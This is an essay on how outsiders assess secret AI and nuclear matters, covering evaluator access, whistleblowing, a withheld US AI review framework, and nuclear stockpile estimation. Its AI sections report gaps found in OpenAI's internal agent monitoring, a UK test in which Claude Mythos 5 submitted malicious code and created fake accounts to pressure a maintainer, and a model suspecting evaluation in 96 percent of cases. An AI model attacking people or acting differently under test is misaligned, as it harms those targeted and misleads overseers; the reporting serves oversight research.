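In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave a probability *p* to the piece that came next, the loss for that piece is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many pieces. An average loss of 0.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 61 percent for the correct piece, and a loss of 0.40 to about 67 percent.

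In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI reported how well its base models had predicted the company's own code. The nonprofit evaluator METR then calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute.

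OpenAI's researchers could have watched this happen for most of the year. In October, an outsider extending the 2022–25 trend would have assumed one-seventh of the recent rate, and even careful study of the public data would not have revealed the mistake.

The record covers only OpenAI, which chose what to publish and when. Other researchers cannot repeat the measurement without the company's private code. Lower loss usually goes with greater ability, but it does not show which abilities improved or whether the model became more dangerous.

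### Who sets the terms for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can see some of what an AI company keeps private, but only if the company agrees. The company usually decides which version of a model they test, for how long, and whether they can read the model's reasoning or talk to the engineers. It may also ask to review what they write.

METR was unusually clear about the terms of its access in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025). It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI required its communications and legal teams to review and approve the report. Readers could take this into account, but they could not tell what the report would have contained without this requirement.

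In 2026 OpenAI gave two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, deep access to the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and they tested it for three weeks. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports gaps, including that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) when the work began. The findings are credible partly because they embarrass OpenAI, which granted the access. But METR published them on October 22, and they describe the system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI reported in October that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would need access again to test how well the new monitoring works.

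Other researchers can seldom check evaluators' findings, because they don't have the same access and the company may have changed the system since. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests under the same terms, or a company could let evaluators keep full records for a later auditor. A guaranteed right to publish would also help, because if evaluators need permission, the reports that appear may be a biased sample of the ones they would have written, even when every published sentence is true.

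### What employees may report

Employees can reveal problems that a company never shows to evaluators, but breaching confidentiality can end their careers. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign agreements never to criticize the company. OpenAI later released former employees from these terms. That June, current and former employees of several AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that concerned them were legal.

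SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report their concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

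This protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while speeding up a training run may not qualify. The act also does not list journalists among the people an employee may tell, so a report may reach officials but not the public. The federal government now classifies some of its testing, and a state law could not let an employee reveal the results of a classified federal test.

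### A voluntary framework that the public may not read

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order*.

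The US government began reviewing particular models before its evaluation framework existed. According to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. It also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted in July.

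Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order classified the testing process but not the framework, which policymakers expected to read. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to the world just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

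Staff from the White House and AI companies went through the framework on August 4, and people briefed on the meetings described some of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the covered models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that much of the industry did not know the thresholds either, or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

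The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress or the public. The order, however, disclaims any licensing requirement. To judge how voluntary the framework is, an outsider would need its text and some record of what happens to a company that declines to take part.

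The government's first response ran to 132 pages and revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for the defendants that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and could not separate out any part for release. The news site Bot Mutiny, in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), summarized the government's index:

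| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, and here the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, such as the customer lists from which officials say they chose the trusted partners. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications.

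The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that it was not. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows agencies to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. Exemption 5 also looks doubtful for the framework, because courts have generally not let agencies use it to withhold policies they have adopted. The commercial exemption is easier to defend for the lists of partners, since a customer list can be valuable to a competitor. No court had ruled on any of these claims by early November.

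Publishing the framework would still leave the tests secret. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that without the government's evaluations the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks." The testers' competence is also in question. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the process, has lost a third of its staff.

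### Has the federal testing unit stopped publishing?

The Commerce Department has a separate unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department then removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

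On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that this was a pause while officials carried out the June order. Later evidence supports the report. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House that month to let the unit publish its research where possible. In November the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, found that the unit had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. The framework had been complete for three months by then, so the pause had lasted longer than the official explanation would suggest.

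But the unit still publishes some work. In October it helped release DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On November 24 it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure what AI adds to people's abilities. The halt therefore seems to apply to findings about particular models but not to guidance on methods. The instruction is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has exceptions or an end date.

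CAISI's published findings had not covered all models equally. Budd praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and cited its September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A government that publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but withholds those of domestic ones gives the public a biased sample, even if every test is accurate. In late 2024, however, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart jointly published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

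The unit is also becoming less separate from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the unit's senior officials would move there, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others hope the move will bring more attention and money to the unit, which receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader.

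### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access to companies' models, but it regularly publishes its findings. Its budget is about eight times the American unit's, according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Funding alone does not explain the difference in publishing, since the American unit was publishing before June.

In July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and its safeguards against hacking disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. The published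 findings reflected badly on both the institute's test and the company's model.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so good results from such tests are weaker evidence than they look. Outsiders without the institute's access could not have discovered how often the model suspected a test before its release.

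The UK AI Security Institute does not publish everything it learns, and companies that dislike a report could in principle give it less access next time. But it has released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so outsiders can apply similar methods to public models.

### The evidence gap on biological and chemical weapons

Secrecy is most justified where AI might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it also does some of its worst damage to outside assessment there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The experts could not determine how large the danger is, partly because some relevant evidence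 is classified and the law restricts weapons research.

To judge the risk, an assessor would want to know where past attempts to make such weapons failed and whether AI could have helped. Governments know some of this from intelligence and old weapons programs, but the next group could use a public list of obstacles to decide what to work on. Outsiders therefore use substitutes for this information, which give mixed results.

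AI models do very well on written tests, but hands-on trials have been less alarming. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took part. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

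The trial measured uplift, the difference between what people can do with AI and without it, which indicates risk more directly than a score on a written test. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest effect, and it used models that are now more than a year old. A government could run a similar trial with unreleased models and advice from people who know the classified history. The public has no way to learn the result if a government has already done this.

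### What testers could publish safely

Published test results can reveal unrepaired software flaws to hackers, as well as prompts that defeat safeguards. High scores can show criminals which model to use and foreign spies which one to steal. Published test questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without having gained the ability being tested.

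These objections apply much more to some details than to others. Once a model is on sale, attackers can try it, so they learn little from its score. Before release, they cannot use it unless they steal it, though a high score may give them a reason to do so.

| Information | Help to an attacker | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat safeguards, unrepaired software flaws | Direct | Withhold at least until the company has fixed the problem |
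| Questions about making weapons | Possibly substantial | Share with vetted testers only |
| Scores, with a human comparison | Small for a released model | Publish, in broad bands if necessary |
| Number of tests, dates, model version, whether safeguards were on | Very little | Publish |
| Who ran and paid for the test, and who approved the report | None | Publish |

The *Virology Capabilities Test* already works much like this: its creators published the scores but kept the questions private.

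As with tests of nuclear command procedures, a perfect record means little unless readers know the number of tests. If a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. That is nearly 10 percent after 30 tests, but only about 0.1 percent after 3,000. A company or agency that reports only that it found no dangerous behavior could have run either number of tests, and publishing the number would not help anyone attack the model. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, so testers should report how often it appeared to detect a test.

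## How do outsiders learn secret facts, and how accurate have they been?

Outside assessors can sometimes work out what governments and companies won't tell them by requesting records, studying satellite images, reading budgets, interviewing former insiders and using what states disclose under treaties. In a few cases, governments have later released the true figure, so the estimates can be checked against it. The best test is the number of warheads in the American nuclear stockpile.

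### Counting American warheads

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and his colleague Robert Norris published estimates of the stockpile for years while its size was secret. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that it had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, reported that this was 87 away from their estimate of February 2009, an error of 1.7 percent. (Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* puts the gap at only 13 warheads, apparently because it uses a later estimate.)

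Outside estimates of the US nuclear stockpile relied heavily on hints from officials. Kristensen reports in *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* that the agency that maintains the warheads said the stockpile had fallen by about 85 percent from its 1967 peak. The peak was 31,255 warheads, so an 85 percent cut would leave about 4,690, or anywhere from about 4,530 to 4,840 allowing for rounding. Kristensen and Norris estimated 4,650. The government later announced 4,804, as Kristensen reported in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified*.

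The table compares six official counts with the estimates that preceded their release. The last column shows the error an outsider would have made by repeating the previous official count.

| Date of count | Official count | Independent estimate | Error | Error from repeating the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,113 | 5,200 | +1.7% | No recent count |
| September 2013 | 4,804 | 4,650 | −3.2% | +6.4% |
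| September 2014 | 4,717 | 4,760 | +0.9% | +1.8% |
| Announced January 2017 | 4,018 | 4,480 | +11.5% | +13.8% |
| September 2020 | 3,750 | 3,800 | +1.3% | +1.9% |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | 3,708 | −1.1% | +0.1% |

Five of the six estimates were within about 3 percent. The 2014 figures come from Kristensen's *Obama Administration Releases New Nuclear Warhead Numbers*, and the 2020 figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*. The estimates were more accurate than the previous official count in four of the five cases where there was one, but often not by much. Much of their accuracy since 2010 therefore comes from the government's disclosures.

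*United States nuclear forces, 2017* (Kristensen and Norris, 2017), published on January 2, estimated the US stockpile at 4,480 warheads, which was much too high. Nine days later, Vice President Biden announced that the government had cut the stockpile by 553 warheads since September 2015. In *Obama Administration Announces Unilateral Nuclear Weapon Cuts*, Kristensen wrote that the warheads had probably come from the reserve in storage. Retiring a stored warhead mostly changes its official status, which outsiders cannot see in satellite images.

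Estimates of retired warheads waiting to be taken apart have been much less accurate. The Federation of American Scientists estimated 1,750 in early 2021, when the true figure was about 2,000. Its estimate was too low because it assumed that the US government was still dismantling about 300 a year. The federation's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports a larger error in 2024, when the federation estimated 1,336 and the official figure was again about 2,000. The government dismantled only 69 in 2023.

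The current estimate of 1,342 retired warheads, from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), may repeat the mistake. It is right only if the government has dismantled retired warheads at least four times as fast since 2023 as it did that year.

### How a magazine pieced together the hydrogen bomb

Public documents can also reveal how a weapon works. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland, who had no clearance, read published science, visited weapons plants and asked people questions. At his request, a member of Congress sent the Department of Energy questions about plutonium, and the department classified the questions. Morland's article eventually explained the hydrogen bomb's main idea, which the government had kept secret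 since 1951.

The department sued to stop publication. It accepted that Morland had used public sources but argued that the result was Restricted Data and therefore "born secret." In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing. He did not think the article was a manual for building a bomb, but he thought wrongly releasing information about nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than wrongly restricting the press.

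The editors and Morland refused security clearances because accepting them meant promising not to disclose what they learned, so they missed the closed hearing. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended, but could not tell their clients what they had heard.

Chuck Hansen, a private collector of documents on nuclear weapons, had meanwhile written a letter with much of the same information, which a Wisconsin newspaper printed in September 1979. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court ruled on the "born secret" rule, so its constitutionality remained unsettled.

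Morland could not test his explanation, but readers could infer from the government's lawsuit to suppress it that he had got something important right. It is harder to judge how much the article helped other countries. Four countries besides the United States already had hydrogen bombs by 1979, and any other country would first have needed a working atomic bomb.

Hansen kept collecting for the rest of his life, and over 30 years he used the Freedom of Information Act to build the world's largest private collection of unclassified documents on the development of American nuclear weapons. His 1988 book, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons: The Secret History*, reported that early tests had been less successful than officials claimed, with some bombs failing and others producing smaller or larger explosions than the government announced. The collection is now at the National Security Archive.

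Records requests work best for old documents that the requester can name. They are slow, and an agency can refuse. In 2019 the Pentagon blocked the release of the latest nuclear stockpile figure, although the Department of Energy did not object, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*. An agency that does release a document may withhold the most useful numbers, as Strategic Command did with its testing manual.

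Budgets are more current, because Congress has to approve the money before the work is done. Kristensen and colleagues found a request in Pentagon budget papers for a prototype nuclear weapon that F-15E and B-2 aircraft could carry, with work due to start in 2026 and end in 2029. They inferred from the wording that it might have its own engine. Budget papers can reveal a project years before anyone could photograph it, but the plans they describe may change or fail.

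### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

In the summer of 2021, outside researchers used satellite images to find three large fields of missile silos under construction in China, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California identified about 119 silos near Yumen, which the *Washington Post* reported on June 30. On July 26, the Federation of American Scientists announced another 110 near Hami. A US Air Force research institute publicized the third field, in Inner Mongolia, on August 12.

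The sites were easy to recognize once somebody looked in the right place. The Hami field covers about 800 square kilometers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, and builders had put dome-shaped shelters over the excavations. Construction had begun that March, so outsiders found the field within five months. American intelligence agencies probably knew already, since US Strategic Command responded that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along.

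The images couldn't show what China would put in the silos. The 229 silos at Yumen and Hami would hold 687 warheads if each received a three-warhead missile, but only about 23 if China put single-warhead missiles in one in ten and left the rest empty to confuse an attacker. In APLN's *China's New Missile Silo Fields*, a collection of expert comments from 2021, the Vietnamese scholar Ta Minh Tuan wrote that nobody knew how many missiles China would deploy there.

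Outsiders still can't confirm how many of China's new silos hold missiles. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that US intelligence believes China has put missiles in about a third of them. The Pentagon said in its 2025 report that China had probably loaded more than 100. The Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the silo fields with commercial images, has not found enough evidence to corroborate this, but acknowledges that the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted communications.

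The total number of Chinese warheads is more uncertain than the American total because there is no official count to start from. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, since updated) that China had 620 warheads at the beginning of 2026. They think about 34 of these are on launchers, but Kristensen (2026) says there is "considerable uncertainty" about that figure, which depends partly on private remarks by American officials.

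American officials have also struggled to estimate China's nuclear arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* describes declassified American estimates that varied considerably, some of which "seemed downright crazy." The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) considers this potentially feasible. However, China would probably need more plutonium or enriched uranium, and outsiders do not know how much it plans to make.

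Governments can also make satellite images less useful by building under roofs or underground. The federation has criticized Google for agreeing to obscure some of its imagery at governments' request.

### People who talk and treaties that require disclosure

An insider can describe what happens inside a secret facility. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and production figures, for which he spent 18 years in prison. Outside physicists used this evidence to estimate that Israel might have as many as 200 nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues now think Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads but has only about 90, partly because it has a limited number of aircraft and missiles to carry them. Vanunu's evidence was good on how much plutonium the site produced but could not show how much of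 it Israel would turn into weapons.

Other informants have been wrong or have lied. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which American officials repeated before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Outsiders usually can't question a secret source or see the documents, so they need physical evidence or a second, independent source.

Researchers with clearances, such as those on the National Academies committee on nuclear risk, can examine documents directly, but they can publish only what the government allows.

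Treaties have produced more reliable data because each side had to let the other check it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, required regular exchanges of data and allowed inspections at missile, submarine and bomber bases. Before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The United States also published totals, the last of which, for March 1, 2023, listed 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers.

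Even these figures depended on counting rules. The treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, although American bombers normally carry none and can carry many. Kristensen and colleagues instead count about 300 weapons stored at bomber bases, so their total for deployed long-range weapons is higher than the treaty's. Someone who compared the two totals without knowing the rules might think the United States had secretly deployed extra weapons.

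### Which official figures have disappeared

New START expired in February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. The United States and Russia could now each move several hundred warheads from storage onto existing missiles. Under the treaty, inspectors could open a missile's nose cone to count the covered warheads inside, but a missile looks the same in satellite images whether it carries one warhead or several.

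Governments have also stopped publishing most official stockpile figures. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing how many warheads it had available for use or deployed. France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose figures for its arsenal. The latest official American count is for September 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* traces how successive administrations have released and withheld the number.

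Outsiders will therefore have to extrapolate over longer periods. The hidden cut of 553 warheads took little more than a year. If the United States or Russia made a change of that size now, the public might take much longer to learn of it.

New talks could eventually restore some of this information. On November 19, 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing the risks. It adds that President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger powers first make deep cuts.

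### Why software is harder to find than silos

Outsiders have been most accurate about large objects that take months to build and totals they can tie to an earlier official count. They have been less accurate about procedures and intentions. Building a silo field requires roads, diggers and hundreds of workers, but a commander can change a launch procedure by sending a message, and a leader can change a plan without telling anyone.

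Software in nuclear command leaves almost as little evidence. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that despite the secrecy, AI clearly now contributes to many countries' nuclear command systems. But it can report only what people assume about AI's main role in them. By contrast, the institute helps to publish warhead estimates for all nine nuclear states.

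Frontier AI does leave one large trace, the data centers where companies train and run their models. Outsiders can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and read applications for power connections or permits for gas turbines. From the power supply they can estimate the number of chips:

*number of chips = power supply ÷ (power per chip × overhead for cooling and other equipment)*

Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts, each chip with its share of the server uses 1.4 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add 20 percent to that. The site can then run about 60,000 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and averages 40 percent of that, together they could carry out about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

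That is the most compute the company could have used to train one model at that site in that time. It may have used most of the chips to answer customers' questions, or split them among dozens of experiments, and the building would look the same. Outsiders have overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Data centers are therefore better evidence of how much AI a company could train or run than of what any model can do.

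A finished model is even harder to trace. Its weights fit on a few storage drives, and an armed force could run a copy on computers in an ordinary office. Satellite images also can't show improvements in training methods, which Anthropic says explain most of the recent progress.

### AI can help both the searcher and the hider

AI may make some secrets easier to discover. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes programs that scan satellite images, look for suspicious patterns in trade records and help to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. A language model could also compare thousands of budget papers and released documents, doing some of the reading that took Hansen decades. It might find connections that nobody had noticed, but some could be false, and an overworked researcher might accept them.

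The same technology could help a country hide a weapons program. Allison and Herzog worry that AI could replace some of the specialists such a program needs, and 3D printing some of its conspicuous factories. Detection has long depended on finding the plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium, because final assembly can take place in a small laboratory.

They represent the contest with a simple index:

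*relative advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect*

In the model, the ability to hide is set at 20 today and the ability to detect at 50. Subtracting the second from the first gives an index of −30, and a negative number means that detection has the advantage. If the ability to hide doubled twice while detection stayed the same, the index would rise to +30. The model assumes that AI improves concealment smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a limit. Detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments tend to invest in it after a crisis, as they did after learning how much of Iraq's nuclear program inspectors had missed before 1991.

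The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organize the problem rather than a forecast. Their argument that AI companies move faster than inspection agencies is plausible. But a secret program would still need uranium or plutonium, which AI can't supply, and building the plants to make them would take time. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about designing and assembling weapons than about producing their fuel.

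### Checking more without revealing everything

The easiest remedy would be to resume publishing the stockpile count every year. In 2019 an American official defended withholding it, saying that Russia had not become more open in return and that the Pentagon also wanted more openness from China. This is a reasonable complaint about bargaining, but outsiders' estimates had usually been within about 3 percent of the count, and a foreign intelligence service could probably do at least as well. The federation points out that classifying the figure also prevents officials from discussing it in public, so secrecy restricts debate at home more than it hides the arsenal from rivals.

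Fail-safe reviews address how likely nuclear weapons are to go off by mistake, which a yearly count of them would not reveal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The United States held one from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. That review led the Navy to add a coded lock to the launch system on its missile submarines. Congress ordered another review in a December 2021 law, but the government has not published the findings.

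In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of these reviews, covering AI, in every nuclear-armed country. Reviewers can't safely assume that engineers have tested a large trained model thoroughly or that it will behave as designed, as earlier reviewers largely could with the systems they examined. The initiative also warns that people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, and probably help from the companies whose products it was examining.

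Such a review could find dangers that no outsider can see, but the public would still have to trust it. A government could publish a short summary listing the reviewers, the number of systems they examined, how many used trained models, and how many recommendations officials had accepted. An adversary could not learn from this where the weaknesses were. Updating the summary every few years would at least show whether officials were acting on the advice.

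Rival governments need stronger proof. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. The inspectors would start with a warhead they have good reason to think is genuine, such as one they chose at random from a deployed missile, and test whether the object matches it.

The host country sends neutrons through each object toward a set of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that get through would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a count beforehand. If a genuine warhead should let 300 neutrons reach a particular detector, the host preloads 700, and the inspectors read 1,000. Every other detector also reads about 1,000, so the inspectors learn that the object matches a genuine warhead without seeing the pattern. If a fake let 500 neutrons reach the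 first detector, the inspectors would read 1,200 there.

The host might try to cheat by preloading one set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind each object. A cheating host would have a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 3 percent chance of escaping five rounds. Researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016, but with metal cubes instead of warheads.

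Software needs a different technique, the cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a program that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. Auditors whom a government trusts could examine its warning software in secret and record the fingerprint. Inspectors could later check that the fingerprint still matched, without reading the program. Operators can replace software within minutes of an inspection, and hashes would help with this problem if inspectors could check often and trust the machine that calculated the fingerprint.

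A matching fingerprint would show only that the software had not changed since the audit, not that it was safe. The method would be most useful inside one country, where a legislature could appoint auditors it trusted and ask to be told whenever the fingerprint changed.
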